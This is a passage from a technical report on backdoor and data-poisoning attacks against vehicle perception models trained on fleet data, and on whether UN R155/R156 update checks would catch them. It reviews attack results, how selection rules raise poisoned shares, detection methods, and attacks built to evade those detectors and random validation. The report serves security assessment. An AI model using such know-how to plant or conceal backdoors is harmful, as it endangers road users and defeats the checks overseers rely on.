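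The manufacturer's next step also depends on the scope of the analysis. If the analysis covers only the vehicle, the obvious response is the signature check the manufacturer already has. If it includes the pipeline and the risk value is 4, the manufacturer would probably decide to reduce the risk. The standard then requires a cybersecurity goal, for instance that no small group of signs or cars can determine how the model reads a sign. The controls for that goal can be operational as well as technical, so a limit on the number of clips from any one place would qualify.

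A manufacturer that keeps the pipeline out of the item still assumes that the model it signs is clean. If it retains a risk because of an assumption made in the TARA, the standard requires it to record this as a cybersecurity claim, and validation at vehicle level must confirm the claim. An assessor who cannot insist on a TARA for the whole pipeline can therefore ask for this claim and the evidence behind it.

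## Whether an attacker can change a perception model through fleet data

The illustrative risk ratings are based on the assumption that planted clips would teach the model a backdoor. Researchers have tested this assumption many times, mostly under conditions that favour the attacker, and have shown fairly clearly that a driving model can learn a hidden behaviour from poisoned data. There is much less evidence on whether an outsider could get suitable clips past a manufacturer's selection, filtering and labelling.

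Most experiments report attack success, which is how often the model does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present, and clean accuracy, which is how well the model performs without the trigger. The attacker wants to keep clean accuracy high to avoid suspicion.

### Lane detection

The fullest measurements are for lane detection. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on four lane detectors trained on two public datasets. CULane has 88,000 training images, many from busy city streets, and TuSimple has 3,600 from highways. Two of the eight researchers are affiliated with the Chinese carmaker Changan. They used image-generation software to add a patch of mud or a traffic cone to 10% of the training images, and changed the lane labels so that the detector would learn to lose the lanes, shift them sideways by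 60 pixels or rotate them by 9 degrees. The table gives the results for the mud patch, averaged over these errors.

| Detector | CULane: attack success | CULane: clean accuracy, before and after poisoning | TuSimple: attack success | TuSimple: clean accuracy, before and after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 76.4% | 75.0%, 74.2% | 90.8% | 96.8%, 95.7% |
| ADNet | 66.5% | 85.5%, 82.4% | 80.7% | 96.9%, 96.6% |
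| SCNN | 70.7% | 69.8%, 68.8% | 93.5% | 93.8%, 92.3% |
| RESA | 73.4% | 79.0%, 77.4% | 95.4% | 96.8%, 96.7% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. A further test used 100 photographs of real cones, taken by day and night in four closed-road environments. The poisoned LaneATT detector shifted the lanes in 57% of these photographs, compared with 74% of computer-edited images. With simulated rain, blur or obstruction added, the success rate fell to between 45% and 49%. A real object can therefore set off a backdoor planted with edited images. An altered-scene attack depends on planting the backdoor through passing cars' recordings of real objects, which the experiment did not test.

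The attacker in this study had the original training set and knew which detector the victim would use. Knowing the detector helped only a little. Placing the mud at random instead of in the calculated positions lowered average attack success on CULane by about 3 points for LaneATT and 7 for RESA.

Earlier studies had already moved from edited images to real vehicles. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2022) described its attack as the first physical backdoor attack on lane detection and tested it on datasets and real vehicles. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported a success rate about 25 points higher on average than other attacks. But when Liao and colleagues reran both attacks on the LaneATT model and the CULane dataset, the 2024 attack reached 55% and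 the 2022 attack 64%. Researchers tend to test their own attack under conditions that suit it, so a single success rate is weak evidence of how well an attack would work at a carmaker.

### Signs, lidar and whole scenes

The published attack closest to the running example is *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a backdoor in traffic-sign models that is triggered by a mark in fluorescent ink, invisible until ultraviolet light shines on it. Depending on the version, the backdoor makes the model overlook a sign, see a sign on a blank surface or misread one. Yuan, Xu and colleagues tested it in the physical world on conventional detectors and on models that combine vision and language. Their attacker controls the whole training process and uploads the finished model to a public platform, from which the victim downloads it. The paper therefore shows that a model supplier can plant a backdoor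 with a physical trigger in a sign reader, but not that anyone could do so through fleet data.

For lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, *Mirage* (2026) describes an attack that leaves every label correct. The attack adds points to the recordings in a small fraction of the training frames to make the trained detector miss an object or mistake it for a car. An altered upload could work in a similar way, because the attacker would change the recording and the manufacturer would label it. But *Mirage* adds the points digitally, and *MOBA* (2025) criticises earlier digital backdoors for lidar because attackers can rarely reproduce them physically. Its own design models how real materials reflect the laser.

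Segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a category such as road or pedestrian, face the same threat. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) uses driving as its main example and describes an attack during data acquisition, but the images come from public datasets, not customers' cars. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists data poisoning among eight ways to attack a vehicle's vision system.

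### When cars send model updates instead of clips

In federated learning, each car trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the changed model to a server, which combines it with those from other cars. The running example instead uses centralized training, in which cars send clips and engineers train the model. Federated learning gives attackers more freedom because they can make a car they control send any changes to the model, including ones that no set of recordings would produce. The manufacturer also has less to inspect because it never sees the images.

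*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) simulated 40 cars, 4 of them malicious. The model predicted the vehicle's path from camera images, using European driving data. In each of 30 rounds, the server picked 10 cars at random, so on average one of them was malicious, though about 30% of rounds would have had none.

One attack simply tried to ruin the model while looking harmless. Without a defence, it raised the prediction error from about 3 to hundreds of billions. Of eight defences, four still let the error rise above 40, two kept it at around 5, and two held it near its normal level. The researchers had configured the defences with the correct number of malicious cars, which a manufacturer would not know. A second attack planted a backdoor that altered the predicted path when a red square appeared in the image, and common defences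 largely failed against it. The square stopped working when its height fell to around 5% of the image's, and a sticker on a distant sign would be much smaller than that. (A sign reader that first crops the sign out of the image would see the sticker at a larger relative size.)

These results don't carry over directly to central retraining. In a fleet of a million cars, one malicious car in ten would mean 100,000 cars. Two years later, *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) proposed federated learning for models that detect false messages between vehicles. The proposal relies partly on Krum, one of the two defences that had kept the error at around 5. It has no empirical validation, and the paper lists poisoned model updates among the remaining problems.

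### How selection changes the attacker's share

In practice, 10% would be a very large share. If a manufacturer trains on 10 million selected frames and an attacker has planted 1,000 of them, the planted share is 0.01%, a thousandth of the share Liao and colleagues used. At 30 frames per second, each three-second clip in the running example has 90 frames, so the 1,000 planted frames are about 11 clips. The 10 million frames are about 111,000 clips, or five and a half months of what the example manufacturer keeps.

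However, the 0.01% is the share after selection, and the share before selection may have been much smaller. Suppose the cars record a billion frames that they could upload, 10,000 of those frames show a sign with the attacker's sticker, and the selection rule keeps 1% of all frames.

| How often the rule keeps a stickered frame | Planted frames in the training set | Share of 10 million frames |
|---|---|---|
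| 1%, the same as other frames | 100 | 0.001% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.1% |

When planted frames are rare, selection multiplies their share by the chance of keeping a planted frame divided by the chance of keeping an ordinary one. A rule that keeps 1% of frames can raise the share up to a hundredfold. A stricter rule saves the manufacturer bandwidth but increases this maximum.

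Whether real selection rules favour planted frames depends on which images are difficult for the model. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on small image datasets in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*. Over ten rounds, a trained model chose 10% of a pool of new images for labelling. The attackers had added a barely visible pattern to 0.5% of the pool without changing any labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, random selection picked about 9% of the poisoned images. Selection by uncertainty picked 89% after the attackers had tuned their images to make the model uncertain. This raised the poisoned share from 0.5% of the pool to about 4.5% of the images chosen for training, and attack success rose from 16% to 44%.

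The attackers needed access to the model for this. When they tuned the images on a different model, both selection and attack success fell to about the level of random selection. In one test with pictures of clothing, selection by uncertainty picked 2% of the untuned poisoned images and random selection picked 13%, probably because the pattern made the model more confident. An attacker who has extracted the software from a car, which altering an upload may require, might also have the model. Someone who only puts stickers on signs can't calculate which sticker will confuse the model, but they could buy a car of the same make and watch which speed limits it displays.

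Selection can also stop collecting the attacker's images. Once the model has learned to read stickered signs, its confidence rises and the cars stop uploading them. In Zhi and colleagues' tests, the uncertainty-based rules chose most of the tuned images in the first round and few afterwards. An attacker would therefore have to rely mainly on the first release cycle after the stickers go up.

The review *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) warns that choosing the most uncertain samples for labelling "plays right into the adversary's hands". Experiments in *Adversarial Learning* (2017) mixed several selection rules, and the attacker's samples were then selected for labelling less often. For a carmaker, this could mean filling part of the training set with randomly chosen clips. It would help less if clips of the stickered signs were among the most uncertain, because even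 a small quota for uncertain clips would then include them.

### Whether a larger dataset dilutes the attack

The 0.01% figure is much more reassuring if a backdoor needs a certain share of the data than if it needs a certain number of examples. The number of examples probably matters, because the model learns about the sticker only from the frames that show it. If almost all of those frames have the label 80, the association is consistent however large the rest of the dataset is.

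The best evidence comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The researchers also adapted an existing model to a new task using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share.

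*SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern with a higher threshold. In 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. The threshold therefore varies with the model and the task, and neither 250 nor 1,000 is a safe estimate for a sign reader. The attacker also needs enough clean data to keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models reacted to at most 2% of inputs without the trigger.

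Experiments with images have mostly not separated the effect of the number of poisoned images from that of their share of the training data. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested poisoning on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Several image triggers worked poorly when 1% of the data was poisoned, and all worked well at about 5%. Because the dataset size was fixed, the number of poisoned images also rose about fivefold, so this doesn't separate the two effects. Liao and colleagues poisoned the same share of both their datasets, about 8,800 images in CULane and 360 in TuSimple. The attack worked better on TuSimple despite the smaller number, but they attribute this to its simpler highway scenes.

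The language results might not carry over to driving. A trigger phrase is identical every time, whereas a sticker's appearance changes with distance, light and angle, so a sign reader may need more planted examples to learn it. Perception models typically see each image many times during training, while Souly and colleagues' models saw most text once, which could help the attacker. If ordinary graffiti resembles the sticker, the fleet will also supply clips of similarly marked 50 signs correctly labelled 50, which may counteract the planted clips. The attacker then needs an unusual sticker, which is easier for people to notice. Holding the number of planted clips constant while enlarging a driving dataset a hundredfold would settle the question.

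A larger dataset can still help the defender, but only if the training method makes use of it. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs at least *n* clean examples, the best possible defence on a dataset of *N* examples can tolerate on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If 50,000 frames are enough to train a usable sign reader, ten million are enough to train 200 models on separate sets under deep partition aggregation, the voting method that could support a safety case. An attacker who plants 99 frames then can't overturn a reading on which all the models would otherwise agree. But 100 planted frames could produce a tie, and two clips contain more than that. Dividing the data by location would be better, because all clips of one sign would go into the same set and an attacker using stickers would have to alter signs at 100 places.

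### What labelling and filtering do to each route

An attacker who can alter the back end is in the strongest position, because one person can then set both image and label. The lane detection experiments match this situation, apart from the 10% share. Access to labels alone may be enough. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) studies this case with an attacker who works in a crowd-sourced labelling scheme. The worker changes labels on clean images with a particular trigger in mind, and the trigger appears only when the model is in use. A manufacturer that protects its stored images but lets a contractor change labels freely therefore leaves part of this route open.

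An attacker who alters an upload chooses the image, but must also get the automatic labelling to assign a false label. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) finds that attacks on automatically labelled data depend on which label the labelling model is likely to assign. If a fabricated clip clearly shows a 50, it will get the label 50 and teach the model nothing false. This is an obstacle unless the labelling model also has a backdoor. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) points out that automatic labelling separates images from the attacker's labels, but that a labelling model which has learned the backdoor will most likely assign those labels again.

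If the manufacturer also retrains its labelling model on fleet clips, a backdoor could make that model mislabel every later clip of a sign with the trigger sticker, including clips from honest customers. One remedy in the 2023 work is to label a transformed copy of the image, in which the trigger may no longer work. The manufacturer could also train the labelling model only on data that its own staff collected.

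Correct labels are the main obstacle to an attack that alters the scene. Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019) observed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that wrong labels look suspicious to anyone who inspects the images, but that with correct labels the model tends to ignore the trigger. An 80 sign with a sticker is easy to recognise by its digits, so training does little to make the model rely on the sticker. Zhi and colleagues found that one of their two patterns did no better than about 10% in one such comparison, roughly chance for ten categories, even when every poisoned image went into training. The other pattern covered the whole image, which a sticker on a sign can't do.

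The selection rule weakens this obstacle somewhat. Cars upload the clips on which the model was unsure, which leaves out most clear 80 signs. The remaining signs are ones where a sticker could be useful evidence. How much this matters in practice is unknown.

Filters further reduce the number of poisoned clips that reach training. Suppose stickers on 50 signs produce 2,000 uploads in a month. If the filter keeps at most two clips per location, 100 remain, or 0.5% of the month's 20,000 training clips. This limit doesn't stop fabricated clips with false positions, so the manufacturer also needs a limit per car. Looking for strange images is less promising. Liao and colleagues gave 100 poisoned images to Qwen2.5-VL, a general model for images and text, and asked it to find anomalies. It flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud, which is unsurprising because cones and mud are normal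 on roads.

Altering a scene is thus the easiest of the three routes to start but the least likely to work. The illustrative TARA rated its feasibility as medium, on the assumption that the first sticker would work. If an attacker needed two or three quarterly releases to find a working sticker, the attack would take months and the rating would fall to very low.

### The sceptical case and the replies

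Outsiders don't know the selection rules, how many of their clips survived the filter, or which labels those clips received. This probably makes an attack harder, since the attackers in Zhi and colleagues' study lost their advantage without the right model. But random selection still let some poisoned images through, and someone who owns a car of the same make can test a sign with stickers on it after each update. Insiders at the manufacturer or a labelling firm can see much more.

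Retraining on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Liao and colleagues trained their poisoned LaneATT detector on clean data for another 50 passes, and the attack's success rate fell only from 74% to 64%. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor in a language model, but they did not test whether one would survive all the later training that a commercial model receives. Fleet retraining is less favourable to the defender than either experiment, because engineers add new clips to the existing training set. The planted clips stay in it, so every quarterly model learns from them again until someone finds and deletes them.

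An attacker who only wants a car to misread one sign has faster methods than poisoning training data. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a recognition system read it as 80. Petty vandals therefore probably have little reason to poison training data. Poisoning would appeal more to someone who wants a trigger that works across a whole fleet, whenever they choose.

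Even a successful backdoor might not cause an accident. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) criticises research on perception attacks in general because success has no common definition and few studies show that the vehicle does anything dangerous. The lane detection results have the same weakness, since they count points in an image and don't show a car leaving its lane. In the running example, a map that gives the limit as 50 could overrule the sign reader, or the driver could brake. But R155 requires the manufacturer to assess possible harm before it happens, and a fleet-wide fault in a component that controls speed deserves a high rating until somebody shows that these safeguards work.

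All these results come from experiments, and none of the studies documents a poisoned model in a production fleet. The lack of a documented case is a reason to keep the estimated likelihood low, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary software attack. A backdoor causes no incident until someone uses it, and then the incident looks like a misread sign. The manufacturer would have to keep the clip, notice the sticker and search its training data before it could report an attack, and R155 reports go to the approval authority, not to the public. SolarWinds' customers ran backdoored software for about nine months before anyone noticed, even though that backdoor contacted an outside server.

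## Whether the checks before an update would catch a poisoned model

The manufacturer's best chance of finding a backdoor is before the model goes out to the cars. R156 requires the manufacturer to make several decisions before each update, most of them about whether the change needs an authority's approval. Verification and validation check whether the new model works properly, and the manufacturer chooses the tests.

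### The decisions before an update

Paragraph 7.1.1 of the text published by UNECE lists these decisions as processes that the authority verifies when it first assesses the SUMS. The authority does not review the outcome for each update, so the manufacturer in the running example decides for itself, four times a year. Suppose it trained the June model on 60,000 new clips, and sixty of them show a 50 sign with a yellow sticker but are labeled 80. The sign reader feeds a driver control assistance system approved under UN Regulation 171 (R171).

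1. Interdependencies (7.1.1.5). The engineers identify which other systems interact with the updated one. They note that the cruise control acts on the sign reader's output.
2. Type-approved systems (7.1.1.8). They assess whether the update alters any parameter that defines an approved system or that the authority used to approve it. The R171 documents might give a maximum speed, the sensors and the driver warnings, and new weights change none of these.
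3. Functions and legal parameters (7.1.1.9). They assess whether the update adds, alters or enables functions that the car did not have at approval. They must consider whether entries in the information package (the documents filed for the approval) need changing, whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification", and whether a changed function affects the approval. The package describes a camera that recognises speed-limit signs, which is still true, and the June model passes the approval tests when the engineers repeat them.
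4. Safe operation (7.1.1.10). They assess whether the update affects any other system needed for the vehicle's safe and continued operation, or changes what the car could do when it was registered. The June model reads ordinary signs slightly better than the March model, so they see no adverse effect.

The functional safety team would normally contribute to the last decision. *Analysis on Impact of SUMS(R156) Update on Functional Safety* (Talasila, 2026) offers a checklist for determining how an R156 update affects the documents that ISO 26262 requires. But ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, so a team following it has no particular reason to look for a hazard that someone planted.

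The engineers found nothing that affects an approval, and the manufacturer releases the model without seeking an extension of the R171 approval. India's rules on software updates lead to the same result. Under the *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024) from ICAT, an Indian vehicle-testing organisation, a manufacturer assesses whether an update directly or indirectly affects the compliance of approved systems and documents the finding. If the update has no such effect, as with a bug fix, the manufacturer can release it without contacting anyone outside the company.

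Some of the answers would change if the engineers knew about the backdoor.

| Decision | What the engineers conclude | What they would conclude if they knew |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1.1.8, approval parameters | No change | Probably still no change, since no parameter describes signs with stickers |
| 7.1.1.9, information package | Still accurate | Arguably inaccurate, because the car misreads some signs on purpose |
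| 7.1.1.9, test results | Still cover the car | No longer cover it |
| 7.1.1.10, safe operation | No adverse effect | The cruise control may accelerate to a false limit |

As we interpret its wording, R156 gives the manufacturer good reasons to stop the update once it has found the backdoor, but the decisions it requires do little to help the manufacturer find it.

### What the manufacturer has to record

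Under paragraph 7.1.2, the manufacturer must document its update processes and the standards it used to show that those processes comply. For each update, it must record the hardware and software of the approved systems before and after the update, the target vehicles, and whether the update affects compliance or any approval parameter. It must also confirm that the software passed verification and validation.

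That confirmation can be a single sentence. R156 does not require the record to state how many scenes were tested, where they came from or which errors the manufacturer accepted. "The June model passed validation" would satisfy the wording, and in the example it would be true. An auditor who wants more detail has to read the description of the processes or ask for the test reports under paragraph 7.1.1.1, which requires the manufacturer to make relevant information available on request.

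Authorities also need some of this information for recalls, market surveillance and periodic inspections. Paragraph 7.1.1.12 requires a process for sharing it with them, but covers only the software register and the list of target vehicles. An inspector in another country could therefore learn that a car has the June model without seeing why the manufacturer thought that model needed no approval.

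### When new weights change the software number

The RXSWIN changes only when a software change leads to an extension or a new approval, so whether it changes for new weights under an unchanged function description depends on whether those weights lead to an extension.

Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the EU framework for vehicle type approval, an amendment is an "extension" if the particulars in the information package have changed and at least one of three further conditions applies: the authority needs more inspections or tests, information on the approval certificate itself has changed, or new legal requirements have started to apply. The 1958 Agreement makes a similar distinction for UN approvals.

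| Change in the June model | Extension of the R171 approval? | R171SWIN |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, same description, approval tests still valid | No | Stays the same |
| As above, but the information package names the software version | The package needs updating, but this alone is not an extension | Stays the same |
| New weights alter a result that the approval relies on, so the technical service has to test again | Yes | Changes |
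| New weights let the system work at higher speeds than the package states | Yes, in all likelihood | Changes |
| New weights contain a backdoor that the approval tests don't reveal | No, as far as anyone knows | Stays the same |

Two cars with the same R171SWIN can therefore have different models, one poisoned and one clean. The software register shows the difference, because it must list the versions behind each number before and after an update, but someone who reads only the number through the car's diagnostic port can't see it. These conclusions are also an interpretation.

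The authority hears about routine retraining in one case. Under the original R156, a manufacturer that doesn't store the RXSWIN on the vehicle must update its declaration of software versions whenever one of them changes. The June model would then appear in a new declaration, but only as a version number. In September 2026 Japan proposed to delete this duty and require only the link between the versions and the RXSWINs, according to the working papers on GlobalAutoRegs. This would save paperwork but remove a regular signal that a model had changed.

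### The 01 series and the dispute over other regulations

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes the 01 series of amendments as introducing requirements for using the RXSWIN. A companion change added related provisions to R.E.3, the UN's consolidated resolution on vehicle construction, which contains definitions that many regulations share. The United Nations recorded no objections before the series became binding in June 2026. An early draft from April 2024 listed by GlobalAutoRegs would have let countries phase out first registration of vehicles without an RXSWIN by 2028, though the adopted dates may differ.

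According to a paper for the UN task force on cybersecurity and software updates, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the new duty covers every UN approval that a manufacturer assesses when it updates registered vehicles. Each approval needs its own number, unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for that system. If the same camera model also served lane-keeping under Regulation 79 and emergency braking under Regulation 152, the June update would involve three numbers instead of one. Separate numbers make it easier to see which approvals depend on the model, but they probably don't affect when a number has to change, so all three could stay the same.

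The certificates may matter more for poisoning. Declarations and certificates for the SUMS must now state which series of R156 they refer to, because the SUMS may have to change to meet the new requirements (GlobalAutoRegs). When a manufacturer moves to the 01 series, the authority therefore has an occasion to re-examine the manufacturer's processes, including how it validates retrained models.

Negotiators still disagree about the other regulations. In February 2026 the carmakers' association OICA doubted that RXSWIN provisions in each regulation would add anything and warned of a circular reference to R156. France replied that the World Forum had asked for the work, without setting a deadline, and that the EU was preparing similar changes to its own legislation (GlobalAutoRegs). The EU changes matter to the example because new cars in the EU need intelligent speed assistance, which tells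 the driver the speed limit and which the EU approves under its own rules. The RXSWIN for a UN regulation doesn't cover that approval, even if the same sign reader is used for the functions approved under each.

By May the task force had a proposal for thirteen regulations. In September OICA and CLEPA, the suppliers' association, asked to remove a requirement that approvals under R171 and R157 (automated lane-keeping) comply with the 01 series of R156. They also wanted the RXSWIN provisions to apply to older versions of several regulations. The GRVA working party did not adopt the proposal that month and will see a revised text at its next session (GlobalAutoRegs).

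The delay leaves basic questions open. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*, Japan asks whether manufacturers can make updates that affect an approval under regulations that do not refer to the new R.E.3 provisions. It also asks whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval should have access to the software register. Without access, an authority that suspected the June model might need help from abroad to find out which cars on its roads had it.

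The proposal would also require manufacturers to provide technical services with information about the hardware and software that influence a system's performance (GlobalAutoRegs). Although training clips influence the sign reader's performance, they are not software in the car, so the technical service would probably receive the model's version but not the list of clips.

None of these changes would test the model itself.

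### Why ordinary validation misses a trigger

If a fraction *p* of all road scenes contains the trigger and the manufacturer tests the model on *n* scenes drawn at random, the probability that none of them contains the trigger is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is small, this is close to e^(−*pn*). The table shows this probability for a trigger that appears in one scene in ten million.

| Random test scenes | Expected scenes with the trigger | Chance that no scene contains it |
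|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 million | 1 | 37% |
| 30 million | 3 | 5% |
| 100 million | 10 | 0.005% |

If the manufacturer tested a million scenes, it would have a 90% chance of never seeing the trigger. It would need about thirty million scenes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 100 signs an hour, collecting them would take 100 test cars driving day and night about four months, which is longer than the interval between releases.

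The few errors that involve the sticker would also be hard to notice. If the model misreads one sign in 1,000 for ordinary reasons, 30 million scenes would produce about 30,000 errors, and only about three of them would involve the sticker.

The calculation also overstates the manufacturer's chance of detecting the poisoning if the attacker puts no sticker on a 50 sign until after the release. In that case, *p* is zero during validation, and no number of random scenes will reveal the poisoning.

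The attacker has to put stickers on genuine 80 signs before training, so test cars may well film some of them. The poisoned model correctly reads these signs as 80, so the test counts each as a success. The relevant fraction is therefore the share of test scenes that show the sticker on some other sign.

Testing on clips held back from the fleet data can even favour the poisoned model. If the engineers set aside a random tenth of the 60,000 new clips for testing, about six of the sixty planted clips end up among the 6,000 test clips, still with the false label 80. The test then marks the March model wrong for reading those signs as 50 and the June model right for reading them as 80, so the backdoor shows up as an improvement of 0.1 percentage points. To prevent this, the manufacturer needs a test set that its own staff recorded and labelled, separately from the fleet clips. That set would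 contain no false labels from the attacker, but probably no stickered signs either.

Running the new model silently in customers' cars makes *n* much larger. A million cars that each pass 50 signs a day produce 50 million readings a day. Nobody has labelled these, but the manufacturer can compare the new model's readings with the old model's. If the stickers are still up on fifty 50 km/h signs, and 200 of its cars pass each sign daily, the two models might disagree up to 10,000 times a day at the same fifty places. That pattern is hard to miss if somebody groups the disagreements by location. An attacker avoids this check by removing the stickers once the clips have been uploaded, or by using only genuine 80 km/h signs. The comparison also needs an older model without the backdoor, so it would stop working from the second poisoned release onwards.

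### What targeted tests change

In a targeted test, engineers choose scenes that could contain a trigger instead of waiting for one to turn up. For the sign reader, they could take clean pictures of twenty signs that do not show 80, add artificial stickers and check whether the reading changes. Twelve colours, ten shapes, nine positions and four sizes make 4,320 combinations, or 86,400 pictures across the twenty signs. A computer that processes 100 pictures a second needs about 14 minutes to test them all.

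If one of these stickers resembles the trigger closely enough, the test could activate the backdoor however rare the trigger is on the road. The lane detection backdoor that Liao and colleagues tested worked in 57% of photographs of real cones. If the sign backdoor responded to a matching sticker equally often, and independently for each sign, the chance that none of five signs would activate it is about 1.5%. The test uses twenty signs.

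The test can then find the attacker's trigger only if it is on the list of stickers. A small yellow sticker is an obvious candidate, since BSI has published that example. A list of coloured stickers would not include the fluorescent ink in Yuan and colleagues' study, a pair of stickers that work only together, or a traffic cone beside the pole. If there is an even chance that the list includes the trigger, the test finds it at most half the time. That is still far better than testing on random scenes, but the manufacturer cannot measure how likely the list is to include the trigger.

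Stickers can also mislead models that nobody has poisoned, so a failed test does not prove an attack. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used stickers to make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. To help tell a poisoned model from a fragile one, the manufacturer could run the same pictures through a reference model trained only on its own staff's recordings. However, it may not need to know the difference to decide on release. A rule that no sticker covering less than, say, 5% of a sign may change the reading would stop both kinds of model. This is an argument for treating poisoning as a matter of AI safety assurance, because the test does not depend on anyone's intentions.

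### Methods for detecting backdoors

Researchers have developed methods that look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. These methods examine the training data, the model's response to a particular image, or the model itself. Most have been tested on image classifiers much simpler than a complete driving system.

In activation clustering, engineers record the internal values that the trained model calculates, just before its output, for every training clip labelled 80. Genuine 80 signs produce similar values because the model recognises the digits, while stickered 50 signs form a separate group, which a person can inspect, because the model relies on the sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, tried this on American traffic signs, with marked stop signs labelled as speed limits, and identified nearly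 all of the poisoned images. A related method, spectral signatures (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018), scores each image by how far its internal values are from the class average along the direction of greatest variation. In most of their tests on the CIFAR-10 photographs, discarding the images with the highest scores removed nearly all of the poisoned ones.

Both studies used a far higher share of poisoned data than the running example. Sixty clips in a training set that has grown for years may be too few to form a group of their own, and a method that splits the 80 signs into two groups might separate day from night instead.

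STRIP (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests single images by blending each one with several others and checking whether the prediction changes. The prediction for an ordinary sign varies because blending makes the sign unrecognisable, but a trigger tends to survive, so the model keeps predicting 80. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of those with a trigger. A manufacturer could apply it to the June clips before release. On 60,000 clips, a 1% false alarm rate means about 600 to review by hand, which takes one person two or three days at two minutes each. The reviewer would immediately spot a 50 sign labelled 80, but would find nothing wrong with a genuine 80 sign.

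Neural Cleanse, from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), needs the model and some clean images, but not the training data. For each output, it searches for the smallest image change that makes the model give that output for every sign. Making the model classify every sign as a 30 normally requires changing a large part of each image. If the model has a backdoor for 80, a patch the size of the sticker is enough to make it classify every sign as an 80, so 80 stands out from the other outputs. The method flagged all six backdoored models in the study, including one trained on German traffic signs, and none of their clean counterparts.

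Another approach is to train a detector on many models, some with backdoors and some without. The American research agency IARPA funded competitions to build such detectors through its TrojAI programme, and the standards institute NIST ran the tests. Several early rounds used artificial traffic signs placed on street photographs. Competitors typically received about a thousand example models, half of them poisoned. The leading entries did well in those rounds, but the test models came from the same process as the examples. A carmaker would have to train hundreds of poisoned sign readers to build such a detector, and the detector might miss a backdoor whose trigger was unlike those in its examples.

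The methods also lose accuracy when the model does more than choose one label per picture. An object detector, for example, reports the position and type of each sign in a scene. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) developed *Django* because the usual search for triggers worked poorly on object detectors. Across 168 detectors, it beat six earlier methods by up to 38% in accuracy. Neural Cleanse's comparison between labels has no direct equivalent in lane detection, where the output is a set of curves.

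### Attackers who know the detection method

Most of these results come from attackers who did not try to avoid detection. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack designed to avoid it. The trigger, a sticker, changes how the model reads only one kind of sign, for example the 50. The attacker also plants correctly labeled pictures of other signs with the same sticker, so the model learns that the sticker matters only on a 50. Neural Cleanse misses the backdoor because the smallest change that turns every sign into an 80 is no longer small. STRIP misses it because blending in other images disturbs the backdoor. Activation clustering also failed against the attack.

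The study also proposed a better detector. Qi, Xie and colleagues showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023) that an attacker can poison the data so that the model's internal values for poisoned and clean images overlap, which makes methods of this kind miss most of the poison. The attacker also adds correctly labeled images that contain the trigger.

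A roadside attacker might achieve something similar by accident. If the automatic labelling misreads only some of the stickered 50 signs, the rest enter the training set correctly labelled 50. Like Qi and colleagues' extra images, these clips weaken the backdoor but also help to hide it. It is uncertain which effect would be stronger with sixty planted clips.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest supplier that trains the model can build in a backdoor that no efficient test of inputs and outputs will find. The construction uses a digital signature scheme, so only someone with the secret key can produce an input that sets off the backdoor. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on testing alone to clear a model from a supplier it does not trust. The attacker must control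 the model and not just the data, so the result doesn't apply to someone who only puts stickers on signs.

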